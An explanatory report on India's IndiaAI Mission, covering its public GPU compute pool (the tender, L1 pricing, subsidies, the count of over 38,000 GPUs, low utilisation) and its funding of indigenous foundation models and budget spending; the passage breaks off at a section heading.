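# The IndiaAI Mission's targets for public GPU compute and Indian foundation models

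## What India's Cabinet approved in March 2024

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's five-year programme to build up the country's artificial intelligence research and industry. The Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore, or about $1.25 billion according to Analytics India Magazine's *Indian govt endorses IndiaAI mission with ₹10371 crore funding*. A crore is 10 million, so the outlay is roughly ₹104 billion. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) oversees the Mission, and IndiaAI, a division of the ministry's Digital India Corporation, runs it day to day.

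The Mission has seven parts, which officials call pillars. Its best-known promises are a shared pool of at least 10,000 AI chips and large AI models built in India. The two pillars that cover these promises account for 63% of the planned budget.

### The shortage of chips

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on screens. GPUs carry out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. AI models need such calculations on an enormous scale, both in training, when they learn from data, and in inference, when people use the finished model. This calculating power is called "compute", and the GPU has become its standard measure, as Kumar observed in *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy* (2024). The Mission uses the term "GPU" loosely. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Amazon's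 cloud arm and Google among the makers of the Mission's "GPUs", though both design AI chips that are not strictly GPUs. Users rent the chips by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, so 100 chips for a day come to 2,400 GPU-hours.

In October 2023 Indian start-ups and chief executives were petitioning the government to invest in computing capacity, which was scarce and very expensive, according to IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs* (2023). Nvidia held about 88% of the world market, and buyers waited 12 to 18 months for delivery, according to industry estimates in Rediff's *India AI Programme* (January 2024). The state had few machines of its own. Over eight years it had spent ₹1,218.14 crore on the National Supercomputing Mission, an older programme for scientific computing, and gained 24 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second).

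MeitY had already asked seven working groups of officials, academics and company engineers for advice, and their joint report, IndiaAI, appeared in October 2023. The working group on compute listed obstacles including the cost of powerful machines for small firms, poor access outside the big cities and a shortage of skilled staff. It recommended 24,500 GPUs at 17 centres: 10,000 in one large training centre, 7,000 across four mid-sized centres and 7,500 across twelve small ones. The Cabinet relied on many of the groups' recommendations, according to *India's AI Puzzle*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Suri, but it settled on 10,000 GPUs, the number the group had recommended for the large centre alone. The Cabinet did not explain the cut in its statement.

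It was unclear how many GPUs India could use. Two weeks before the Cabinet met, Mohanty and Ranjan (2024) called for a national survey of existing capacity and future need in *India's Compute Conundrum*, because no reliable measure of either existed. In May, after closed-door meetings with officials, founders and researchers, Mohanty (2024) reported in *Compute for India* that some people doubted the demand would materialise at all. Anecdotally, most Indian start-ups were running finished models, which takes far less compute than training new ones, but Mohanty did not have the usage data to judge whether the doubts were justified.

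### "10,000 or more" GPUs

According to the Cabinet's statement on PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, the compute pillar will comprise "10,000 or more Graphics Processing Units (GPUs), built through public-private partnership". The plan also includes a marketplace for AI services and ready-made models.

The Cabinet's target of 10,000 chips is firm, but most of the other terms are not. A public-private partnership could mean chips that the state buys and a company operates, or chips that a company buys and the state subsidises, and for months officials described several versions. In January 2024 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, spoke of putting capacity both in private data centres and in those of C-DAC, a state-run computing organisation. By May the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was offering to pay up to about half the cost of new infrastructure,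 with vouchers for users as another possibility, according to Rediff's *Govt to Fund AI Compute Infrastructure*. In July the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told a summit that "we will procure" the chips, which suggests a purchase (Northeast Herald, *Global IndiaAI Summit*, 2024). Rediff's *India's AI Mission*, from that September, has Krishnan still describing two models that the ministry was attempting. The public might end up owning all of the chips under one of these designs and none under another, and 10,000 chips would meet the Cabinet's target in either case.

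The Cabinet also dropped the working group's performance specification for the large centre, which was 40 exaflops from 10,000 GPUs, or 4 petaflops per chip. That is a peak rating, far above what a chip sustains in practice. The Cabinet's target counted only chips, so 10,000 old or weak ones would also meet it. Mohanty considered the target modest even with the best chips, comparing it with the capacity that Meta alone expected to have by 2025, equivalent to 600,000 Nvidia H100s.

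The statement also doesn't specify how much the GPUs should be used. Outlook Business' *Cabinet Approves India AI Mission* reported that another minister, Piyush Goyal, promised access for start-ups, academia, researchers and industry on the day of the decision, but machines can sit idle even when people have access to them. The only deadline in the Cabinet's decision is the end of the Mission's five-year term in 2029. MeitY set itself an earlier deadline of March 2026 for making the GPU servers available.

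### "Indigenous" foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as translation, tutoring or answering questions about a government scheme. Large language models (LLMs), which work with text, are the best-known kind. A large multimodal model (LMM) also handles images, sound or video. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models with more parameters generally have more capacity to learn but also cost more. The Mission has supported the Bengaluru company Sarvam, two of whose models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

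Developers can build a model in two ways. Training from scratch, or pre-training, starts with random parameters, and the model learns everything from the developer's own data. Fine-tuning starts with a model that someone else has trained and released, and trains it a little further on, say, Hindi court judgments. Fine-tuning can cost a tiny fraction of what pre-training does, but the result still depends on the original developer's choices about data and design.

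The pool of GPUs matters for training models from scratch. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, according to a figure Mohanty cites. That is the work of a one-petaflop machine running for 3,640 days. An H100 might sustain 0.4 petaflops on this kind of job, so the run would need about 218,000 GPU-hours, or nine days on 1,000 chips. Leading models since then have needed many times more compute, but a pool of 10,000 good GPUs is enough for an Indian team to do serious training if it can get a large block of them at once.

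The Cabinet assigned a new IndiaAI Innovation Centre to develop and deploy "indigenous Large Multimodal Models (LMMs) and domain-specific foundational models in critical sectors". The Cabinet's statement gives no number of models, deadline or quality standard. In one of its headlines, the government promises only "investment in development" of indigenous models, which it could deliver by spending money.

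In December 2024 a member of the lower house asked for the Mission's targets. MeitY's answer, *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), repeated the figure of 10,000 GPUs but set no target for models. It gave only the aim of developing and deploying indigenous LMMs "trained on India-specific data" and reported several rounds of consultation. An August 2024 answer in the records of the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024), refers to "indigenous LLMs", whereas the Cabinet had approved multimodal models. This may be loose drafting rather than a change of plan, but it is hard to tell without a written target.

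Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), released on the day of the decision, describes the Innovation Centre as "a leading academic institution" that would itself lead the development of the models and retain top researchers. Much of the development work has since gone to start-ups.

The most ambiguous word in the 2024 wording is "indigenous", which could refer to where a model was trained, whose data was used, who owns the developer, or whose chips did the training. Using Indian chips is out of reach for now, as the ministry concedes in a statement of 25 March 2026 that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", quoted in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. When MeitY launched the Chariot-1 models in November 2026, it described them as pre-trained from scratch in India, according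 to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), which would make them indigenous in a fairly strict sense. The 2024 wording did not require this. A fine-tuned American or Chinese model could have qualified, as could a poor model that nobody used.

### How the Cabinet meant to divide the money

*Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), MeitY's 20 December 2024 answer to Parliament, gives the planned split. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

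| Pillar | Planned outlay (₹ crore) | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (includes the models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
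| **Total** | **10,371.92** | |

The five smaller pillars fund AI start-ups, university courses and training labs, applications that address public problems, a platform for sharing non-personal data, and tools and guidelines for responsible AI.

The target of 10,000 GPUs was modest for the compute budget. In October 2023 the ministry was considering a cluster of 25,000 GPUs at ₹8,000–10,000 crore, or ₹32–40 lakh per chip. If the state had paid half of that, the most Krishnan offered, the ₹4,563 crore compute budget would have covered about 23,000 to 28,500 chips. This estimate is rough because the budget also had to fund the marketplace and chip prices change. It still suggests that the government could have exceeded its target from the start, provided private companies paid the rest.

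Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that compute did not deserve the largest share of the budget. Computing gets cheaper every year without Indian subsidies, the paper argues, and a GPU is nearly worthless within eight years or so, whereas India has data in its many languages that the chip industry will never supply. The planned outlay on compute is about 23 times that on the datasets platform, which lends the argument some support. The point about GPUs losing value is weaker, because it assumes that the state buys the chips. If the state subsidises rental instead, the companies that own the hardware bear most of the loss. Cheaper chips in 2030 would also have done little to help a start-up facing a year's wait in 2024.

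### When a target counts as met

Because the Cabinet left so much undefined, any verdict on the Mission depends on what one counts. A GPU passes through four stages. It is contracted, or "onboarded" in the ministry's term, once a company has committed it to the Mission. These companies, which the ministry calls "empanelled providers", are private cloud firms that it has approved by tender. The GPU is installed when it is running in a data centre, allocated when the Mission grants a particular user time on it, and used when that user's work runs.

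The gaps between these stages are wide. In mid-2025 the Mission had approved 34,333 GPUs and providers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. In February 2026 the Mission's portal offered around 40,000 and users had 15,114 in use, according to *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) from the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank. Official wording tends to hide the difference. In a December 2025 paper, the government's Press Information Bureau wrote that India had "achieved 38,000" GPUs against a target of 10,000, but the ministry later described the same total as "onboarded". Similarly, the 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) are hours that the government had sanctioned by July 2026, and users may not have run all of them.

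The Cabinet used the word "built", so a chip can reasonably count toward the 10,000 target only if it has at least been installed, not just contracted for. But the Cabinet also wanted to widen access to computing, and the stages after installation matter more for that.

For models, the Mission first selects a team's proposal for funding. The team may then release a model for others to try. Outsiders may test it independently, which matters because developers choose comparisons that flatter their own work. Finally, people or institutions may adopt it for real tasks, whether or not it has been independently tested. The headline on ANI's report also mislabels the first stage, describing 20 indigenous models as "selected" when the text concerns 20 proposals. The Cabinet promised "development and deployment". Selecting a proposal achieves neither, and a released model that nobody uses has been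 developed but not deployed.

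## The GPU target: from 10,000 to more than 38,000

India signed up its first 10,000 GPUs in early 2025, about a year after the Cabinet's decision, and the official count has since reached 38,231. Private companies, not the government, own these chips and rent them out at prices agreed in a tender. The government pays part of the rent.

### The tender and the subsidy

On 16 August 2024 the IndiaAI division invited companies to supply AI computing to start-ups, researchers, universities, small firms and government bodies. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical evaluation, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The ten included large groups such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications as well as specialist cloud firms such as Yotta and E2E Networks. Officials opened the ten companies' price bids on 22 January 2025.

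Each company quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it wanted to supply. The lowest bid for a type became its "L1 price", and the other bidders could supply that type only if they matched it. E2E made the lowest bid for the Nvidia H100 SXM, the version made for large training servers, at ₹170 an hour, so any rival that wanted to supply it had to accept the same price. Approval lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12.

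Users book chips through the Mission's online portal, and the Mission pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. The government therefore pays only when someone uses a chip, and the provider bears the cost of idle ones. Adding chips to the list costs the government almost nothing, which helps explain how it overshot its target so easily. If users ran all 38,231 GPUs around the clock at the average L1 price of about ₹115, the 40% share would be roughly ₹1,540 crore a year, a third of the five-year compute budget. Actual use has been far lower, and for its latest round the ministry has agreed to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders, as Business Standard reported in October 2026.

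L1 prices depended on how much competition there was. In the first round, Locuz set the L1 price for a server with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at ₹4,152 an hour, or ₹519 per chip, while E2E offered a single A100 for ₹151. Locuz's on-demand prices were all about 11% below the market prices listed beside them, which suggests that nobody was bidding against it. The official discounts are also unreliable. E2E charged the same price per H100 for one chip as for a server of eight, yet the ministry reported a discount of 65% on the single chip and 88% on the server, because it had used a much higher market price per chip for the server.

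In later rounds, companies had to bid at or below the existing L1 prices, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). A newcomer, Cyfuture, bid exactly 10% below them on several of the main chips and became the L1 bidder for each. Cyfuture seems to have based its bids on the old prices rather than on its own costs.

### The official count

| Date | GPUs | What the figure counts |
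|---|---:|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 18,693 | Chips offered by the ten qualified bidders |
| 21 March 2025 | 14,517 | Chips offered at L1 prices |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | Approved chips after two rounds |
| 25 March 2026 | 38,231 | Chips onboarded to the portal |

The first figure was for GPUs offered by bidders, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the newer H200s, according to Business Standard. Six weeks later, about 4,200 fewer were on offer at L1 (lowest-bid) prices, presumably because some bidders had not yet agreed to match the lowest bid. By the end of May, the first-round total had recovered to 18,417. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) reports that a second round with seven bidders, four of them new, added 15,916. Yotta agreed to supply more than half of these, in the form of 8,192 Nvidia B200s, a newer and more powerful chip.

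The count has grown much more slowly since then. *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) gives a March 2026 total of 38,231, only 3,898 more than ten months earlier.

The safest figure is still 38,231, though some reports from 2026 give larger numbers. Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026), from 29 June, has "45K GPUs" in its headline, but no official count supports it. In August, a junior minister's reply to the lower house listed 15 providers, up from 14, but gave no new GPU total, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, put India's stock at around 62,000 at a summit in late February, about a month before the ministry announced 38,231, according to Priyadarshini's *MeitY's Abhishek Singh* (2026).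 He may have been including chips outside the Mission, or chips that the government had promised but not yet received.

Even that figure combines very different chips. A B200 and an L4, a small Nvidia chip, each count as one GPU, though the B200's L1 price is seven times the L4's. The chips are spread across data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. A team training a large model therefore depends less on the size of the national pool than on the largest block of GPUs that a single provider can offer in one place.

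### When India passed 10,000

The government sent the winning companies letters of intent on 7 February 2025, eleven months after the Cabinet's decision. By 21 March the companies had offered 14,517 chips at L1 (lowest-bid) prices. India therefore passed the 10,000 target in contracted chips in February or March 2025.

The installation date is less certain. On 7 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the upper house that 14,461 of the 18,693 chips were already installed and "available for immediate use", according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). If so, India had 10,000 installed GPUs before it had contracts for them. Outlook Business' *India to Have Own GPUs in 3 to 4 Years* reports that, at an event for the Mission's first anniversary, Vaishnaw said 14,000 GPUs were "available now" and compared them with the 650 in the country's biggest supercomputer.

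Four months after the February statement, the installed total had risen only to about 17,300. Singh reviewed progress with the providers on 16 June 2025, and Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* describes how far each had got:

- E2E had installed all 1,256 of its GPUs.
- Yotta, the largest supplier, and NxtGen had each installed about half.
- Cyfuture had 80 running out of 1,184, so the company with the lowest prices in the second round had hardly any chips to rent at them.
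- Jio was still buying 752 H200s and 268 AMD chips.
- CtrlS had shown purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation.

First-round companies had until 7 August to finish, six months after the letters of intent, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*.

Vaishnaw's statement about "immediate use" is hard to reconcile with Yotta still waiting for half its chips in June. The February figure may have included GPUs that the companies owned but were renting to other customers. Even on the more cautious reading, India had more than 10,000 GPUs installed by mid-June 2025, well before the ministry's deadline of March 2026.

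If the February figure is right, 77% of the first-round chips were in place before the Mission had signed up any providers. In that case, the first round mostly made existing chips cheaper for Indian users and added fewer new ones than the headline number. Some companies may have bought chips because they expected the tender, so the Mission could deserve partial credit for those. It deserves more credit for the second-round chips, since providers still had to buy many of them.

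The June review appears to be the last published count that separates installed chips from contracted ones.

In March 2026, the same month the ministry counted 38,231 GPUs, a parliamentary panel still referred to delays in procuring the original 10,000. Both accounts can be correct, because the ministry was counting chips that companies had committed, whereas "procuring" normally means buying, and the state had bought none of the pool. There had also been real delays. The ministry opened the first price bids more than ten months after the Cabinet's approval, and some winning bidders were still waiting for hardware in mid-2025.

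### What users pay

The L1 prices below come from the ministry's two published price lists and are for renting one chip by the hour without a long booking. The last column shows the price after the full 40% subsidy.

| Chip | First round (₹) | Second round (₹) | User pays (₹) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia B200 | – | 323.00 | 193.80 |
| AMD MI300X | 210.28 | 168.22 | 100.93 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170.00 | 153.00 | 91.80 |
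| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 140.00 | 84.00 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 151.00 | 135.90 | 81.54 |
| Nvidia L40S | 75.00 | 67.50 | 40.50 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64.00 | 57.60 | 34.56 |
| Nvidia L4 | 50.00 | 45.07 | 27.04 |

The official price of an H100, ₹92 an hour, is the second-round L1 price of ₹153 less 40%. The H200 is cheaper, even though it is an improved H100 with more memory. L1 prices depend on who bid to supply a given chip and how much they wanted the business, so they are a poor guide to the chip's value.

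The government more often advertises a price of ₹65. Vaishnaw told the lower house that this was the average subsidised price across 34,381 GPUs, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. That average is plausible, because ₹115 less 40% is ₹69. But *India's AI Moment* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), gives ₹65 as the price of "38,000 plus high-end GPUs", which is misleading because none of the high-end chips in the table costs that little on demand, even with the full subsidy. Only the L40S, the Gaudi 2 and the L4 do, and these are cheaper or older chips that teams would more often use to run finished models than to train large ones.

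The ₹115 average is doubtful. In February 2025 MeitY put the average L1 price at ₹115.85 for all GPUs and ₹150 for the "higher precision" ones, which made up 15,120 of the 18,693. If both averages weighted every chip equally, the higher-precision chips alone would bring the overall figure to ₹121, even if the others were free. The ministry must have calculated at least one average differently, perhaps by averaging the entries on its price list, where an L4 counts for as much as an H100.

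Long bookings also bring the average down. The first-round list has 15 options for renting a single chip. Their L1 prices average about ₹144 on demand and ₹103 for a twelve-month booking, or ₹86 and ₹62 after the subsidy. A user who commits to a year can get an H200 for ₹60. The ₹65 figure is a fair guide for someone who makes a long booking or needs only a modest chip, but a start-up that wants H100s for a few days can expect to pay about 40% more.

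### Bigger goals

At the AI summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, Vaishnaw announced 20,000 additional GPUs "in the coming weeks", which would take the pool past 58,000. Telecom Live's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* reports a larger plan from the same summit, under which more than 50,000 new GPUs would be in place within six months, with 20,000 already in the pipeline and separate orders for another 40,000. Ten days later Vaishnaw raised the goal to at least 200,000, according to Angel One's *India Targets 200,000-GPU Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Mission*.

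The source of the goal of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 is harder to identify. In the remarks that Priyadarshini reported, Singh said that "a minimum of 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs will be required" if 100 to 200 million Indians start using AI services. He was estimating need and gave no date, and he expected private companies to supply part of the capacity in return for government incentives. The goal may also come from adding up the summit announcements of 38,000, 20,000 and 40,000 GPUs, which total 98,000.

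The official count is far below 100,000 GPUs. The six months Vaishnaw allowed at the summit ran out in August 2026. In July, he assured industry leaders that capacity would grow but gave no number or date, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The bidding round Business Standard described in October is for 10,000 new GPUs, half the number that Vaishnaw said in February would be added within weeks. Added to the March count, they would bring the total to about 48,000.

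By August 2026, the government had also ordered a machine of its own, a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops) for a National Informatics Centre data centre at Shastri Park in Delhi, according to ANI. The state's two existing AI systems, AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi-AI, are rated at a combined 410 petaflops from 656 A100s. If the ratings are comparable, the new system would be almost three times as powerful as both together.

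The state-owned machine would still be small beside the rented pool. At the 4 petaflops per chip that the 2023 working group assumed, 1.1 exaflops is only 275 chips. At a stricter rating of 1 petaflop per chip, it would be 1,100, or about 3% of the pool's 38,231 chips. The advantage of owning the machine is that the state can decide who uses it and keep it after the providers' contracts expire.

A second phase of the programme, "IndiaAI Mission 2.0", could pay for a much larger expansion, but there is no sign that the Cabinet has approved it. ANI's account of the August reply to Parliament does not mention it, and the October bidding round was still part of the original ₹10,372 crore Mission.

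## How far the GPUs are used and the budget is spent

In early 2026, users were running about a fifth of the GPUs that companies had committed to the IndiaAI Mission. The Mission had spent ₹276 crore by the end of 2025, less than 3% of its five-year outlay. Low GPU use contributes to the low spending because most of the compute subsidy is due only when someone uses a GPU.

### How many GPUs are in use

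The most detailed count comes from a letter IndiaAI sent to the empanelled providers, which the Economic Times reported. According to veda.ng, a personal site that relays the newspaper's figures, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs. The Mission had assigned 12,638 of these (38%) to users, who were running 7,418 (22% of the total). telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), a short notice from 4 March, also puts use at a fifth.

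The Takshashila Institution gave a figure twice as high in February 2026, 15,114 GPUs in use. The two counts probably define use differently, and Takshashila may well have counted every assigned GPU, whether or not it was running. Its figure is 38% of the roughly 40,000 GPUs it counted in the whole pool, and the letter gives the same share for assigned GPUs. The letter's total of 33,099 GPUs is about 5,000 below the official count of 38,231, so it may be older or leave out some providers.

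If so, 7,418 is the better figure for use. But the 22% rate is hard to interpret because it is a share of committed GPUs, not installed ones. Providers had installed about 17,300 by June 2025 and have presumably added more since. If they had installed only that many when IndiaAI wrote its letter, 43% were in use. The rate for installed GPUs is therefore probably between 22% and 43%, which leaves more than half idle.

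A single customer can also change these numbers a lot. The model builder Sarvam reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, about a third of the GPUs in the letter's "assigned" column. The count could therefore fall by thousands when one such grant ends.

The GPUs have few users. Takshashila put the number at just over 300. According to veda.ng, a February reply to the upper house lists 305 beneficiaries, though the site notes that the categories may overlap.

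### What 93 lakh GPU-hours leaves out

Vaishnaw told Parliament in July 2026 that the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission*. The full pool of 38,231 GPUs could supply about 918,000 GPU-hours a day, so all the hours sanctioned in the 16 months since the portal opened would keep it busy for only about ten days.

The official total of 9.3 million GPU-hours for all 237 projects almost certainly leaves out some users, so it doesn't show that the GPUs are badly underused. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs running for six months would alone use about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice that total. The size of Sarvam's award is credible, because the reported bill of ₹246.71 crore is about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the ₹134 L1 price of an H100 booked by the month. The letter's usage figure doesn't fit the official total either, since 7,418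 GPUs running day and night would use 9.3 million hours in under eight weeks.

The most likely explanation is that the ministry counts the model builders separately. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying that teams building foundation models get their compute free, while other work gets the usual 40% subsidy. Sarvam's reported subsidy was 40% of its bill, so the full subsidy cannot have applied to every team. If the terms differ between the two groups, the ministry may well keep separate totals for them too.

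On that reading, the 9.3 million hours cover only universities, small firms, government bodies and start-ups that are not building foundation models for the Mission. Even if they used every hour, that would equal only about 800 GPUs running continuously since March 2025, or 2% of the pool. These are the users for whom the Cabinet promised to widen access, so this figure is more troubling than the overall rate of use. The number of projects the ministry has approved is at least growing, from 190 by late March 2026 to 237 by July, an increase of a quarter.

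### Who can get a GPU

Applicants must qualify before they can book GPUs. According to Takshashila, a start-up needs recognition from the government's industry department and a record of work in AI. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (at least five papers cited at least five times each) or an equivalent citation record. Small businesses and government bodies can also apply. All applicants must submit supporting documents and a detailed project proposal.

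The wait depends on the size of the request. The Mission automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours once a month, and one of its committees reviews anything larger. A single server with eight GPUs would use 5,000 GPU-hours in 26 days. The average approved project is for about 39,000 GPU-hours, so most of the hours granted must have gone through the committee.

According to Outlook Respawn (2026), founders have complained that even after approval, renewals are uncertain and leases for some fine-tuning work are limited to seven days. That is enough time for a small fine-tuning job that works the first time, but awkward for a team that has to check the results, correct its data and run the job again.

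Omprakash Subbarao, who heads an R&D arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Business Standard that serving applicants in order of arrival could favour institutions that already have staff to write proposals. Subbarao would give priority to researchers working on safety and on multilingual language technology. Priority would matter a great deal if GPUs were scarce, but most of the pool is idle, so faster decisions would help these researchers more.

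### Why GPUs stand idle

Takshashila says low use "may" result from bureaucracy. It argues that the subsidy lowers the price for users but also delays them, because subsidised GPUs are limited and the government has to vet applicants to prevent waste. It proposes instead giving users vouchers to spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards, on condition that they publish the models and data they produce. Vouchers would remove the wait for a particular allocation, but someone would still have to decide who receives them.

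telecomlive's notice also mentions slow allocation, and adds long deployment times and the finances of the companies that use the chips. The last of these is easy to underestimate. An average project of 39,000 hours on H100s would cost its owner about ₹36 lakh (roughly $40,000) even after the full 40% subsidy. A cheap GPU is still expensive for a university laboratory or a start-up with no revenue, and the cost falls due while the project is still an experiment.

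The Mission's way of distributing work leaves some providers with idle GPUs even when others are busy. According to Communications Today, requests for a given type of GPU go first to the company that set the L1 price, and other companies get work only when that company is full. A company that matched the L1 price is therefore eligible for work but not guaranteed any. It must also connect its systems to the portal before it can receive work, and by late April 2025 only Yotta, E2E and NxtGen had done so. These rules explain which GPUs are idle better than why so many are, since with enough requests the overflow would reach the other companies.

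The remaining possible explanation is weak Indian demand. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." This is strong evidence that low uptake had outlasted the Mission's first year, because the official had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because uptake measures only how many GPUs people end up renting. It would also be low if founders wanted GPUs but gave up on the application form.

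Less than two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies had funding but were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. If that is right, India has both idle GPUs and a shortage, which is possible because GPUs are not interchangeable. An idle Gaudi 2 does not help a company that wants several hundred recent Nvidia chips in one data centre next week, nor does a suitable chip that it must wait a month to book.

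Other calls for more GPUs are weaker evidence of present demand. Singh's estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs concerns future use, and the parliamentary panel's question about late GPUs concerned supply. *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that industry wanted the Mission's outlay doubled, but those asking included the companies that supply AI infrastructure. A ministry official said the ministry had received no such proposal and was not considering one. By then, the Mission had spent only a small fraction of its existing budget.

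Slow access and weak demand are probably both reasons why GPUs sit idle, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributes. Knowing how many applications the Mission has rejected, and how long the successful ones took, would do much to answer this. If thousands of qualified teams are waiting, the committee is what limits use, but if the queue is short, more GPUs will only add to the idle ones.

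### Guaranteed purchases and sales abroad

The ministry's two remedies, which Business Standard reported in October 2026, deal mainly with the providers' finances. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. An official said this would help the companies attract investors.

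Under the guarantee, the government would bear the cost of idle chips rather than the provider. Sahdev's point about GPUs losing value is therefore a stronger objection to the guarantee than to the rental subsidy.

It could also cost more than the ₹4,563 crore planned for the entire compute pillar. Running 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years comes to 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost ₹5,037 crore at the average L1 price of about ₹115 an hour. The real bill should be lower, since long bookings are cheaper and users may pay back part of the price. If users booked all the hours and covered their usual 60%, the government's share would be about ₹2,000 crore. The commitment would also run until at least late 2031, more than two years after the Mission's term ends.

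The other remedy is to let providers rent GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The providers asked for this, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grows. It costs the state little and makes use of idle GPUs. The February 2026 budget may also help, since it offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers around the world from Indian data centres.

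Once a provider has a customer abroad, it will have little reason to keep chips free for Indian start-ups, because commercial rates will be higher than L1 prices. The ministry would then need a way to reclaim the GPUs. It will also need to say whether a chip rented to a foreign company still counts towards India's public pool, because otherwise a reported rise in use could come entirely from foreign customers.

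Neither remedy directly shortens the application process, but the guarantee might help indirectly, because officials who have already paid for GPU time have a reason to allocate it quickly.

### The money, year by year

India's financial year runs from April to March. The government sets a budget estimate before the year begins, updates it partway through in a revised estimate, and later reports what it spent. The figures below come from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a review of MeitY's budget by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

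| Year | Ministry asked for (₹ crore) | Budget estimate (₹ crore) | Revised estimate (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

In its first full year, the Mission spent 3.5% of that year's original budget. In nine months of 2025-26, it spent 13% of the original budget, or 32% of the reduced one. The committee singled out the 32% figure. The finance ministry had cut the 2025-26 budget as part of a wider reduction across MeitY's programmes, which had spent little in the first half of the year. For 2026-27, the Mission received half of what MeitY had asked for.

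MeitY told the committee that the Mission was only in its second year. It said early work had gone into setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that activity had accelerated "in recent months". This explanation is fair for 2024-25, when the government had no providers under contract until near the end of the year. It is less convincing for 2025-26, because more than 14,000 GPUs were already on offer at L1 prices when that year began.

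The committee was not satisfied either, and asked for the reasons for low spending although it had already printed MeitY's explanation. Its chairperson, Nishikant Dubey, urged the ministry to strengthen financial discipline. The committee also raised concerns about hardware costs, supply chain delays, and the power and water that data centres consume. It did not mention idle GPUs in its recommendations on the Mission.

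The ministry also gave the committee a more specific list of targets than the Cabinet had approved. It includes 3,000 "sovereign" GPUs, in addition to the private providers' GPUs, and at least 15 to 20 AI models.

IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the five-year outlay, according to MeitY's reply to the upper house that month, which veda.ng cites. This is higher than the ₹276 crore spent by the end of December partly because it covers almost six more weeks, and partly because an agency can receive money before it spends it. In August 2026, veda.ng still listed everything received after 9 February as unverified.

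### Why the Mission spends so little

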